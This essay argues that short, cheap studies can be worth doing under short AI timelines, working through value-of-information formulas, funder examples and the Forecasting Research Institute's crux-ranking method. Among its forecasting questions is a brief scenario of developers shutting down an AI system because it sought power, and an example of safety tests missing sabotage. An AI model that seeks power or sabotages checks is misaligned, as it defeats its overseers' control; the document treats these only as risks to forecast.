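# Quick, cheap research that can change decisions when AI timelines are short

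## What is the case for research when little time may be left?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some people who study the subject expect it within a few years. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario, predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. If these forecasts are roughly right, governments, AI companies and the foundations that fund AI safety work have little time to make some very large choices. They also have to decide whether to use their people and money in the meantime to keep studying which choices are best or to start acting on a best guess.

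A person's timelines are their probabilities for when transformative AI will arrive. Short timelines put much of the probability within about five years. Direct action is work that aims to change outcomes directly, such as building safeguards, drafting law or campaigning. Research here means finding out which direct action is best. An engineer who builds a tool for monitoring AI agents is therefore taking direct action, even if her employer calls her a researcher. An analyst who compares two monitoring rules before a regulator picks one is doing research.

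A decision window is the period in which someone can still change a given choice. Windows often close through ordinary events, such as a bill passing, a grant going out or a company releasing a model. The window for decisions about outside audits of AI companies seems to be open now. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) described audit requirements slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and bargaining in Congress. Until these requirements are final, evidence about what auditors need can still change them. That depends on uptake, meaning that the decision-maker acts on the finding rather than praising it and voting as already planned.

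### How soon forecasters expect it

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimate for the first general AI system was November 2030 as of late October 2026, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The expert panel surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects a much later date. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that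 most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If they do agree, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave 2047. An AI Impacts survey of 1,580 published AI researchers, reported in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), produced a median of 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

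Part of this gap comes from differences in the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human. Lifland and colleagues forecast a narrower milestone and assume that nobody slows AI development. Wording alone can shift forecasts by decades. When AI Impacts asked researchers about the automation of every occupation, instead of every task, the median moved from 2042 to 2098, and Portfolio notes that AI Impacts cannot fully explain why.

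The rest of the disagreement is about evidence. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks in real work than the short-timeline forecasts project. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. That is some reason to discount the 2047 and 2050 figures, although underestimating 18 months of progress does not show that a forecaster is wrong by twenty years. Which of these dates to plan for is also disputed, but the case for quick research requires only that early arrival is likely enough to take seriously, as it is on these numbers.

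### The argument against research

Suppose the forecasts of short AI timelines are right. A foundation commissions a two-year study of where its money would do the most good, and by the time the report arrives, companies have trained the systems it was about and the legislature has adjourned. Even an excellent report would be too late to inform those decisions. The researchers were probably among the few people who understood the problem, and they could have spent those two years building safeguards or arguing for a law.

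This worry is common among people close to the subject. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Eli Pariser (2026) reports that people at a yearly gathering of AI researchers, executives, activists and funders felt the time left before "some very big civilizational decisions" was uncomfortably short. Lifland and colleagues now say that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, it is extremely urgent to pause or slow frontier development. Someone who agrees with them will ask why anyone should run surveys.

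A post on the blog Multiplier examines the effect of delay for a different investment, a two-year master's degree in public policy. The student would start in January 2027 and would be 40% more effective per year afterwards, until 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033 and no later work counts, the two options are equal: seven years of ordinary work without the degree, or five years at 1.4 times the effect with it. The post rejects this calculation because important decisions are spread over time, with some already made and others coming after the first transformative systems. The degree comes out ahead under a rough distribution from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later.

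The post then adds leverage, meaning how much one person's work can change a decision. It argues that early work has more leverage because fewer people are doing it and because it is easier to see which companies, techniques and politicians will matter. The post therefore multiplies the weight of the years before 2029 by three and divides the weight of the years after 2036 by three. Rescaled to a total of 100 points, the weights are 44 before 2029, 24 for 2029–2032, 19 for 2033–2036 and 13 for later years. The student now gives up the 44 points before 2029 for a 40% gain on the 43 points from 2029 to 2036, and ends 2036 with about 60 points instead of 87. The post concludes that it is better to reach the fire at once "with a less powerful hose".

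The multipliers are guesses. According to the post, they come from an internal survey about a slightly different question and may be totally wrong. But the general argument still holds with different numbers, and it applies to a two-year study as much as to a two-year degree.

The argument applies much less to a short study. Suppose the weights stay the same, the early points are spread evenly over 2027 and 2028, and the same person spends only the first three months on a study. They would give up about 5.5 of the 87 points. The study is worthwhile if it makes their remaining work up to 2036 about 7% better, whereas the degree would have had to make it twice as good. A 7% improvement is a modest requirement if the person is unsure which of two quite different projects to work on, but a study has almost no chance of meeting it if they already know.

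### The four premises

The case for research under short timelines is therefore a case about particular questions. It holds for a question when four things are true of it:

1. The stakes are high, and the best choice is uncertain.
2. Someone can answer the question quickly and cheaply.
3. The answer arrives inside the decision window.
4. Someone with the power to change the choice would act on the answer.

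All four premises in this list have to hold, though it is easy to treat three as good enough. In each invented case below, one premise fails and the other three hold.

An AI company discovers that intruders could steal its most capable model through a known hole in one server. No engineer is free to repair it for three weeks. A consultant offers to spend two of those weeks, for $10,000, comparing a repair then with a repair next year, and the head of security would follow the advice. The company should decline. A great deal is at stake, but the right choice is obvious, and the report could only confirm it or get it wrong. (The first premise can also fail from the other side. The organisers of a conference may be thoroughly unsure which of two venues to book, and it hardly matters.)

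Suppose a foundation has $40 million and three years to choose between two ways of protecting hospitals from AI-run cyberattacks, and nobody knows which works better. A field trial would settle the question, and the director has promised to follow the result, but the trial takes 30 months and costs $30 million. That would leave the foundation six months and $10 million to act on what it learned. If the choice governed a national budget of $4 billion, the same trial would be cheap, at less than 1% of the money at stake, but it would still be slow.

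In the next case, the research is fast by the usual standards of policy research but still too slow to affect the decision. A legislature will vote in four weeks on which of two kinds of audit to require of AI companies, and the bill rules out any revision for five years. The committee chair doesn't know which kind is better and would gladly follow a sound comparison. Researchers could produce one for $20,000, but it would take six weeks.

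In a final example, a company plans to release a powerful model in four months, and its staff disagree about which of two safety tests to run first. Six weeks of work shows that the favoured test misses sabotage that the other one catches. Only the chief executive can change which test runs first, and she has said she won't, whatever the researchers find. She keeps her word, so the finding is correct, cheap and early but has no effect on the release.

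A question has to pass on every count, so moderate confidence in each premise leaves low confidence in all of them together. If four independent premises each have a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 24%. Economists would start from the value of information, which is how much better a decision should turn out if someone answers the question first, and then multiply it by the chance that the answer gets used.

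A small, short study can sometimes greatly change the views of people who follow AI timelines full-time. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, which adds up to at most 44 weeks of work, less than a year for one person. According to Mother Jones, METR reported on 5 November 2026 that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts and named the METR report as the biggest single source of the change. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027, as the blogger Zvi noted in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Earlier that year, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that replaces a company's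 human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August the project had described its timelines as barely changed.

Two objections limit how much this shows. Zvi thinks the people who changed their minds should have done so months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. If he is right, the report was worth so much only because its readers had neglected evidence they already had. I think this is a better criticism of the readers than of the research, since a finding that gets people to use old evidence still changes what they do. The other objection is about whether people will accept the report's findings. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, citing its value to competitors, and Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of fast-takeoff scenarios who wrote that the report "is missing too much".

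METR also got access only because Anthropic allowed it, so the speed of the study depended on the goodwill of the company being studied. The people known to have changed their views are forecasters, who now call for a pause but cannot order one.

Other short studies need no such access. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey that asked just 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow if AI sped up AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. That is little money and time for a decision that governs millions of dollars.

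### What the argument leaves out

The case for quick research is that, for some questions, spending the next few weeks on finding out does more good than spending them on acting. A person can believe that research is valuable in general and still reject this for every question under consideration. The general claim is weaker and much easier to defend, because it needs no deadline and no particular reader. The AI Impacts survey supports it well. Researchers have repeated the survey since 2016, and over that time the median date for machines that outdo people at every task has moved from 2061 to 2042, which is worth knowing. But the team collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, too late to help a funder with a choice to make in early 2025.

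The argument also doesn't support programmes that need a decade, such as a new mathematical theory of how AI systems form goals, or a study that follows children who grow up with AI tutors. It doesn't support exploratory work with no decision in view either. Multiplier is more critical of research aimed at longer timelines, because more people will be working on the problem by then and the researcher has to speculate about conditions that may be quite unlike today's.

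Such programmes may still deserve money on other grounds. A ten-year project that starts in January 2027 finishes at the end of 2036. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert puts only a 25% chance on AGI by 2039, even assuming that it comes this century, and on that view the project will probably finish in time. It would finish about nine years after AGI arrives if Lifland and colleagues are right.

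## How is the value of a quick answer calculated?

A study is worth the improvement it makes to a decision, minus what it costs. Statisticians worked out how to calculate that improvement in the 1960s. Raiffa and Schlaifer (2000), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, first published in 1961, developed ways to apply the theory of utility and subjective probability to typical sampling problems, and Ronald Howard's paper *Information Value Theory* followed in 1966. Health economists now use the method to judge which medical trials to fund. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* notes that it works for any problem that can be stated as a decision under uncertainty. A foundation's choice between two AI safety programmes is one such problem.

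Take an invented funder with $100 million to spend evenly over 24 months on programme A or programme B. A might train engineers to secure AI companies' servers, and B might campaign for a law that makes the companies do it themselves. The funder thinks there is a 0.4 probability that B is the stronger programme. In that case B yields 3 units of benefit per $1 million and A yields 1. With probability 0.6, A is the stronger programme and yields 2 units, while B yields 0.5. (A unit is whatever the funder wants more of.)

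Given these beliefs, A yields an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6 units per $1 million, and B yields 1.5. The funder therefore starts with A, despite a 40% chance that this is the wrong choice. In *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020) explain that for someone who cares only about average results, the best choice today is the option with the highest expected payoff, however uncertain the evidence. The uncertainty matters when the funder separately decides whether to find out more before spending the rest.

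### Perfect and imperfect answers

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average gain from removing all the uncertainty before choosing. Write V(d, s) for the value of option d when s is the true state of the world, E for an average weighted by probability, and max for the best option available. Then:

EVPI = E[max V(d, s)] − max E[V(d, s)]

Both terms average over the possible states and pick the best option, but in a different order. In the left term, the funder learns the true state before picking an option, while in the right term the funder must pick one option for all states. With perfect information, the funder in the example would choose whichever of A and B is stronger, for an average of 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4 units per $1 million. Without it the average is 1.6, so perfect information adds 0.8 units per $1 million.

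No study of this question can be worth more than the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). De Neufville's MIT lecture *Information Gathering as a Strategy* therefore presents EVPI as an upper bound. EVPI is also quick to calculate because it requires no details of any study. A proposal that costs more than this bound can be rejected without reviewing its methods.

Real studies make mistakes, and the expected value of sample information (EVSI) allows for them. If x is the result of a study, then:

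EVSI = E[max E[V(d, s) | x]] − max E[V(d, s)]

The inner average covers the states of the world that are still possible after result x, and the outer average covers all the results the study might produce. The funder has to do this calculation before anyone knows x, so it has to work out what it would do after each possible result.

Suppose a study identifies the stronger programme correctly 80% of the time, whichever programme that is. It will favour B in 44% of cases, made up of 32% where B is stronger (0.4 × 0.8) and 12% where the study is wrong (0.6 × 0.2). After a result in favour of B, the probability that B is stronger rises from 0.4 to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. B then has an expected yield of 2.32 units and A only 1.27, so the funder switches to B. In the other 56% of cases the result favours A, so the funder keeps funding A and gains nothing from the study.

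All the value therefore comes from the switches. A correct switch gains 2 units per $1 million, because B yields 3 where A would have yielded 1. A mistaken switch loses 1.5.

0.32 × 2 − 0.12 × 1.5 = 0.46

For a study that is right 95% of the time, the same sum is 0.38 × 2 − 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.715. The cheaper study makes four times as many errors but provides nearly two-thirds of the value. With these payoffs, however, a study that is right less than about 53% of the time is worth nothing, because A would have the higher expected yield even after a result in favour of B.

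### Answers that cannot change the choice

Now suppose that the funder gives B only a 0.1 probability of being stronger. A then has an expected yield of 1.9 units per $1 million, and B has 0.75. The funder runs the 80% study, and the result favours B. The probability that B is stronger rises to about 0.31, but A still has the higher expected yield, at 1.69 against 1.27. The funder stays with A, as it would have after the opposite result.

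If the funder would pick A after every possible result, the study is worth zero, even if it is free and takes an afternoon. The funder learns something, but its decision is no better than before, so the two terms in the EVSI formula are equal and their difference is zero. Before paying for a study, the funder can write down what it would do after each result. If the entries are all the same, it should not pay for the study.

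Close decisions can still be worth studying. In the original example, the expected yields are 1.6 and 1.5. If A were certain to yield 1.6 and B were certain to yield 1.5, the funder could just as well toss a coin. But the averages are close only because two large differences nearly cancel out. Choosing the weaker programme, whichever it is, loses at least 1.5 units per $1 million, and a study helps most in near-ties of this kind.

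### Time, uptake and cost

An EVSI of 0.46 per $1 million applies only to money that the funder can still move, and only if the funder moves it. The study also has a price. Putting these together gives:

Net value = u × R × EVSI − C × v

Here u is the probability of uptake, R is the money still uncommitted when the answer arrives, C is the cost of the study (both in millions of dollars), and v is what the default programme achieves with $1 million.

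R shrinks every month. Health economists used to overlook part of this when they valued trials. They multiplied a trial's value per patient by the number of future patients, and subtracted only the patients in the trial. *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* (2008) argues that they should also subtract everyone treated outside the trial before the results arrive, including during follow-up and analysis. With that correction, trials are less often worth running, and those that are tend to be smaller. For a funder, the equivalent of those patients is money already spent or promised under contract. If half of the remaining budget is committed to A in signed multi-year grants, R is only the other half.

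A shorter horizon can also reduce the value of research more than proportionally, even to zero. *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size* considered a new trial of interventions to reduce drinking among people with HIV in East Africa. If the programme would run for 20 years, perfect information was worth up to $14.8 million. If it would run for only 10 or 5 years, perfect information was worth nothing at any price per healthy year of life in the range recommended for the region, because the best choice was already clear and no result could have changed it.

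Uptake enters the calculation in a similar way. Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2008), in *The Value of Implementation and the Value of Information*, pointed out that the standard formulas assume everyone adopts the best option as soon as the evidence identifies it. They replaced the value of the best option with an average of all the options' values, weighted by the probability that people actually use each one. They call the gain from perfect information under those weights its "realizable" value. This value is zero if the information changes nobody's behaviour, however large the ordinary EVPI is.

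One of their examples was orlistat, an obesity drug that UK guidance recommended but only about half of eligible patients received. In a deliberately simple model, perfect information about the drug was worth about £2 million across all eligible patients, while getting the drug to all of them on the existing evidence was worth £6.8 million. Similarly, if a funder keeps ignoring good evidence, an adviser may do more good by changing how the funder makes decisions than by giving it another report.

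Imperfect uptake can greatly reduce the value of an answer even when people do respond to it. In *Adjusting estimates of the expected value of information for implementation*, Andronis and Barton (2015) valued a trial of two chemotherapy combinations for lung cancer, with 450 patients on each. Doctors were splitting their prescriptions equally between the two. The trial was worth £25 million on the usual assumption that doctors would all switch at once to the better combination. When Andronis and Barton assumed instead that its share would rise steadily from 50% to 75% over five years, the value fell to £8 million. That rate was a guess based on discussions with experts in cancer commissioning, and the result depended heavily on it.

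For the invented funder, u is the chance that it will switch to B when a result favours B. This is narrower than how often it follows research, because the funder already pays for A and has nothing to change when a result favours A. A funder that accepts every result in favour of A and 30% of those in favour of B will act in line with about 69% of its studies, but the formula should use 30%.

The last term is the cost. The money for a study would otherwise have gone to A, so each $1 million spent means losing 1.6 units. This figure may be too low if researchers are scarce, as people who favor direct action argue. In that case, v should also include what the researchers would have achieved by building safeguards or drafting law.

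### A quick study against a more accurate one

Two teams have each offered the funder a study. The first would take 3 months, cost $1 million and have an 80% chance of being right. The second would take 18 months, cost $3 million and have a 95% chance of being right. The funder will keep paying for A while either study runs, and if the result favours B, there is a 30% chance that the funder will switch.

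| | 80% study | 95% study |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1M | $3M |
| Answer arrives | month 3 | month 18 |
| Money left to move | $87.5M | $25M |
| Gain per $1M with certain uptake | 0.46 | 0.715 |
| Total gain with certain uptake | 40.3 | 17.9 |
| Total gain at 30% uptake | 12.1 | 5.4 |
| Cost at 1.6 units per $1M | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| **Net value** | **10.5** | **0.6** |
| **Net value if spending after month 12 achieves nothing** | **3.6** | **−4.8** |

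The quick study has a much higher net value, mostly because it arrives sooner. Three-quarters of the budget has been spent by month 18, so even a perfect study delivered then at the same price would have a net value of only 1.2 units. To match the quick study, the 95% team would have to report in about seven months without charging more.

The bottom row of the table adds a deadline of one year, perhaps because the legislature will have settled the question by then, or because companies will have trained the systems that both programmes were meant to influence. The quick study still leaves nine months in which its answer is useful, and the funder will spend $37.5 million in that time. The 95% study arrives six months after the deadline, so the funder loses the study's entire cost.

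The quick study can also be worth running even if the funder is unlikely to act on it. With the deadline at month 12, it breaks even if the funder has about a 9% chance of switching when the result favours B. Without a deadline, about 4% is enough. The 95% study needs about 27% even without a deadline, so the assumed 30% is only just enough.

Assuming equal uptake favors the quick study, however, because a board that would dismiss three months of work might trust a larger and more careful study. If the funder's chance of acting on the quick study stays at 30%, the 95% study becomes more valuable once the chance of acting on it exceeds about 86%, provided that it arrives before any deadline. Few funders are that likely to act on a study, but a government department that commissioned it and promised in writing to follow it might be.

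### When the quick study loses

The quick study isn't worth running when the default is clearly better. If B has only a 0.1 probability of being stronger, the study cannot change the choice, and the funder loses the 1.9 units that $1 million would have produced through A. The 80% study has value only when that probability passes about 0.16, and the probability must be somewhat higher for the study to cover its cost.

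An early deadline can also make the quick study a loss. If the funder must commit the whole budget by the end of month 2, an answer in month 3 is too late and the net value is −1.6. Even a deadline after the answer arrives can be too early. At 30% uptake, the funder needs about $11.6 million left to redirect, or nearly three months of spending, for the study to break even, so the deadline can't be earlier than late in month 6.

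Very low uptake has the same effect. With a 2% chance of switching and no deadline, the study produces about 0.8 units of benefit and costs 1.6. Improving its accuracy wouldn't be enough to cover the cost, since even a perfect answer at the same cost and speed would produce only 1.4 units.

Stopping work to wait for the answer is a less obvious way to lose value. The calculation so far assumes that the funder keeps paying for A during the study, so the only added cost is the study's price. Suppose the funder instead freezes all spending for the three months. If it can spend the frozen $12.5 million later with the same effect, the net value rises slightly, from 10.5 to about 12.2, because the answer can then guide the whole budget. If the lost months can't be made up, the funder forgoes 20 units of work through A and the net value falls to about −9.5.

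Pausing makes more sense when a choice is hard to reverse. *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* shows that the value of waiting can be estimated as the EVSI of the evidence that arrives in the meantime, which has to outweigh the losses from delay. Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues give the example of a treatment that requires expensive buildings or equipment. A health service can choose to fund the treatment only within a research study until the results arrive, which avoids spending heavily on something it may soon abandon, but patients outside the study go without in the meantime. A funder could likewise begin with a small pilot of A and sign no long contracts, though this would mean a slower start if A turns out to be the right choice.

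### Limits of the calculation

The probabilities in the example are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If the funder gives B a 0.2 probability of being stronger instead of 0.4, the net value of the quick study falls from 10.5 units to 0.3. If the study is also right only 70% of the time, it can no longer change the choice, and the funder loses 1.8 units. Neither change is extreme, because people often can't say whether they believe something with probability 0.2 or 0.4, and a research team has an incentive to be optimistic about its own accuracy.

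The ranking of the two studies is much less sensitive to the assumptions than the estimated value of either one. With B at 0.2, the 95% study has a net value of about −3, so it is still the worse choice. With the original beliefs, the slower study would come out ahead only if the quick study's accuracy fell below about 58%. The model is therefore better for choosing between ways to answer a question than for showing that the question is worth answering. Anyone who uses it for the second purpose should try a range of probabilities and check whether the net value changes sign.

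The formulas also cover only the options that someone has listed, but good research sometimes turns up a new one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the quick study will reveal a programme C, which yields 5 units per $1 million whichever of A and B is stronger. At the same 30% uptake, this raises the net value of the study from 10.5 to about 14.3. Nobody can estimate that 5% with any confidence, but leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero. The omission can also make a study look more valuable than it is, because a careful comparison of A and B may encourage the funder to stop looking for other options when both are poor choices.

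Most large decisions involve more than one person, which can raise or lower the value of a quick answer. If three board members must all agree to switch, and each has an independent 30% chance of doing so, the chance of a switch is less than 3%, which is below the break-even point even without a deadline. But several funders can read the same report. Five funders that each face the same $100 million choice, with 30% uptake each, would together gain about 59 units from one $1 million study, though each might wait for another to pay for it. If all five move their money to B, its yield per $1 million may also fall as the best opportunities run out, an effect the model doesn't include.

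Even in health care, where outcomes are easier to measure than in AI policy, few real decisions draw on this method, according to Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues. Journals publish more and more of these analyses, but decision-makers find them complex and hard to interpret, and suspect that they miss important uncertainties. Some of that complexity comes from simulations that can take a lot of computing time. The funder's calculation needs only a budget, four yields, three probabilities, a date and a price, so a person can redo it in a few minutes when one of them changes.

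## Which uncertainties should be investigated first?

A funder has to choose a question before estimating what a study of it is worth, and anyone who works on AI risk could list dozens. One way to choose is to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change a person's belief or decision on a larger matter. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute searched for the cruxes behind one belief, the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and ranked them by a single score.

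### From interviews to a ranking

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction (a world population below 5,000) by 2100. They then suggested events that were at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, such as 2030, and would greatly raise their estimate. They chose the best event, said what their estimate would be if it happened, and usually repeated the process for two later dates. The interviewer drew the answers as a tree leading from near-term events to extinction. Interviewees could win $1,000 if their ideas produced one of the most valuable questions.

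Most of the ideas were too vague to forecast, so a team of question writers turned them into 75 questions with explicit conditions. One is whether AI systems will take away basic freedoms from many people by 2030. The answer is yes if, for example, AI systems in some country keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for at least three months.

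Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The researchers shortlisted questions using these snap judgments and the guesses of five colleagues who knew the experts' views well. The same superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The second estimate is a conditional forecast, which is a probability for one event given that another does or does not happen.

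The probability of extinction if the event doesn't happen can be calculated from a forecaster's other estimates. Someone who puts extinction at 10%, the event at 20% and extinction after the event at 30% must put extinction without the event at 5%, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Forecasters often got this wrong at first. Some gave numbers that made extinction together with the event more likely than extinction overall, and the survey software prompted them to try again.

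Thirteen of the 75 questions received these longer forecasts. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the public forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts rated random selections from the short list. On average, the experts put the risk of extinction at about 17% and the superforecasters at 0.25%.

### How the score works

The score is high when an answer would change a person's estimate a lot and has a fair chance of doing so. It depends on entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For an event with probability p, entropy in bits is:

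H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is zero if the event is certain to happen or certain not to, and it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 50%. Let U be extinction and C the event in the crux. The value of information (VOI) is the amount by which the answer should reduce the entropy of U, on average:

VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))]

The appendix of *Conditional Trees* writes this with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, but the average over both answers is the same. No question can have a VOI above H(P(U)), because that is all the uncertainty there is to remove. Dividing by this limit gives the percentage of maximum value of information:

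Score = VOI / H(P(U))

A score of 5% means that the person expects the answer to remove 5% of their uncertainty about extinction.

The institute gives two illustrations in its report on a related experiment that brought opponents together, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. There U is an existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. A worried participant puts the risk at 25% and names a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The entropy starts at 0.811 bits and becomes 0.335 or 0.878, for an average of:

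0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.769

The answer therefore removes 0.042 bits on average, or 5.2% of the original uncertainty. In the more likely case the participant ends up less certain, because 29.7% is closer to 50% than 25% is, but the 20% chance of good news more than offsets this.

In the other illustration, a sceptic puts the risk at 1%. The crux again has a 20% chance of happening, and the estimate becomes 3.37% if it does and 0.41% if it doesn't. The sceptic starts with only 0.081 bits of entropy, and learning the answer removes about 0.0075 bits, or 9.3%. Rosenberg and colleagues chose the numbers in both illustrations to match the median score of participants' best cruxes, which was 5.29% among the worried and 9.53% among the sceptics. The formula reproduces both figures apart from rounding.

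The sceptic's crux scores nearly twice as high, although it removes less than a fifth as many bits. The division is deliberate, because without it almost every question would look worthless to someone who is already nearly certain. But it also means that a higher score for one person doesn't imply that the answer would do more good.

### What the scores showed

Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the superforecasters found those from the interviews nine times more informative, on average, than the popular platform questions (average scores of about 1.2% and 0.12%; p = .025). The gap was slightly larger among questions with later dates, but it was not statistically significant.

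| Question | Source | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over 1 million people by 2050, and the global response is ineffective | Interviews | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI takes away basic freedoms from many people by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system by 2050 because it sought power | Interviews | 1.59% | 3.00% |
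| Experts conclude by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible | Interviews | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AGI that pursues the goals people intend exists by 2070 | Interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it can make superintelligence pursue intended goals | Platform | 0.28% | Not asked |
| Machines match human intelligence by 2040 | Platform | 0.14% | 4.19% |

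With so few forecasters, one person can decide a question's rank. One superforecaster gave the question about basic freedoms only a 0.5% chance of a yes, but said that a yes would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scores 25%, while the other seven answers average about 0.5%. Without it, the average for the interview questions due by 2030 would fall from about 1.2% to 0.8%. The question at the top of the table also ranks first because of one strong opinion. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant, so another eight people could easily produce a different ranking.

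The comparison also favoured the interview questions. The researchers had chosen most of them for high scores, based partly on the judgments of the same eight people, whereas the platform questions only had to be popular. As a check, the researchers included two interview questions picked at random from the bottom half of the list, and these scored 0.26% and 0.02%, about the same as the platform questions. Two questions are weak evidence, but they suggest that much of the advantage came from writing 75 questions and discarding most of them.

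The finding may not hold for experts. They rated only two of the platform questions, and they rated the one about machines matching human intelligence above 9 of the 11 interview questions they saw. Colleagues who tried to predict the experts' preferences did badly, and for questions due by 2030 their rankings were strongly negatively correlated with the experts' own. A researcher who wants to know what would change a minister's mind should therefore ask the minister, because even close colleagues may guess wrong.

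The ranking also treats each question separately, although their answers can overlap. Seven of the superforecasters later estimated the risk under all 16 combinations of answers to four high-scoring questions. On average, their estimate would rise to 10.7 times its starting level if all four events happened, and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. Two of the seven had raised their own estimates about fourfold since the main survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. On average, the group had expected only two of the interview questions to change its estimates by that large a factor. McCaslin and colleagues say the increases may have come from events in the intervening months or from thinking through the scenarios.

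The interviews turned up subjects that forecasting sites neglect. Concrete harms from AI made up 20% of the topics in the interview questions, compared with 7% of topics on the sites. But the project ran from May 2022 to October 2023, which is slow for a method that might guide quick research. The interviews and the superforecasters' ratings probably took only about 90 hours of participants' time, judging by their planned lengths. Staff also had to write, review and revise the questions, and the researchers name the amount of labour required as a main limitation.

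They recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future. Five interviews with two questions each, with eight forecasters each spending 20 minutes per question, would take 5 hours of interviews and about 27 hours of forecasting. A small team could probably do that in two weeks. Language models may also speed up the writing of questions. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a very small contest in which judges found a model's cruxes more informative on average than people's.

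### A change of belief and a change of decision

In decision theory, information is valuable to the extent that it improves decisions. The institute's score instead measures how much information changes a belief, and its formula doesn't include decisions. McCaslin and colleagues argue that high-scoring questions are likely to be more useful for future decisions, but they did not test this in their study.

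The institute's two illustrations show how a crux's score can differ from its value to a decision. Suppose a funder will spend its money on AI safety if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above 2%, and on malaria otherwise. A funder with the worried participant's views starts with an estimate of 25% and ends at 6.2% or 29.7%. It funds AI safety in every case, so the crux has no value to its decision despite scoring 5.2%. A funder with the sceptic's views starts at 1% and would fund malaria nets, but it would switch to AI safety if the event happened and its estimate rose to 3.37%. With a threshold of 10%, only the worried funder's crux could change where the money goes. The scores don't depend on the threshold, so they are the same at 2% and 10%.

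Some people's thresholds are very low. One sceptic told Rosenberg and colleagues that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity warrants the same policy response as a 25% chance. An answer that moved this person from 1% to 25% would score extremely well but would not change which policy they prefer.

A question can also score zero and still be very valuable. For example, a regulator might have to choose between two ways of auditing AI companies and plan to toss a coin because she has no idea which is better. One method would reduce the risk of a catastrophe from 10% to 8%, and the other would do nothing. A forecaster who knows this, but not which method works, puts the risk at 9%. If only the forecaster learns which method works, the estimate stays at 9% and the question scores zero, because the regulator will still toss a coin. But if the regulator learns the answer, she picks the method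 that works and the risk falls to 8%.

Even when a crux is relevant to a decision, the score may not show which choice is better. Rosenberg and colleagues think most of their participants treated each event as a clue about the kind of world they would be in. For instance, a forecaster may become more worried if a government passes strict AI rules, because something alarming probably prompted the rules. The rules might still reduce the risk. If they do, a legislator who read the forecast as advice would vote against a law that helps.

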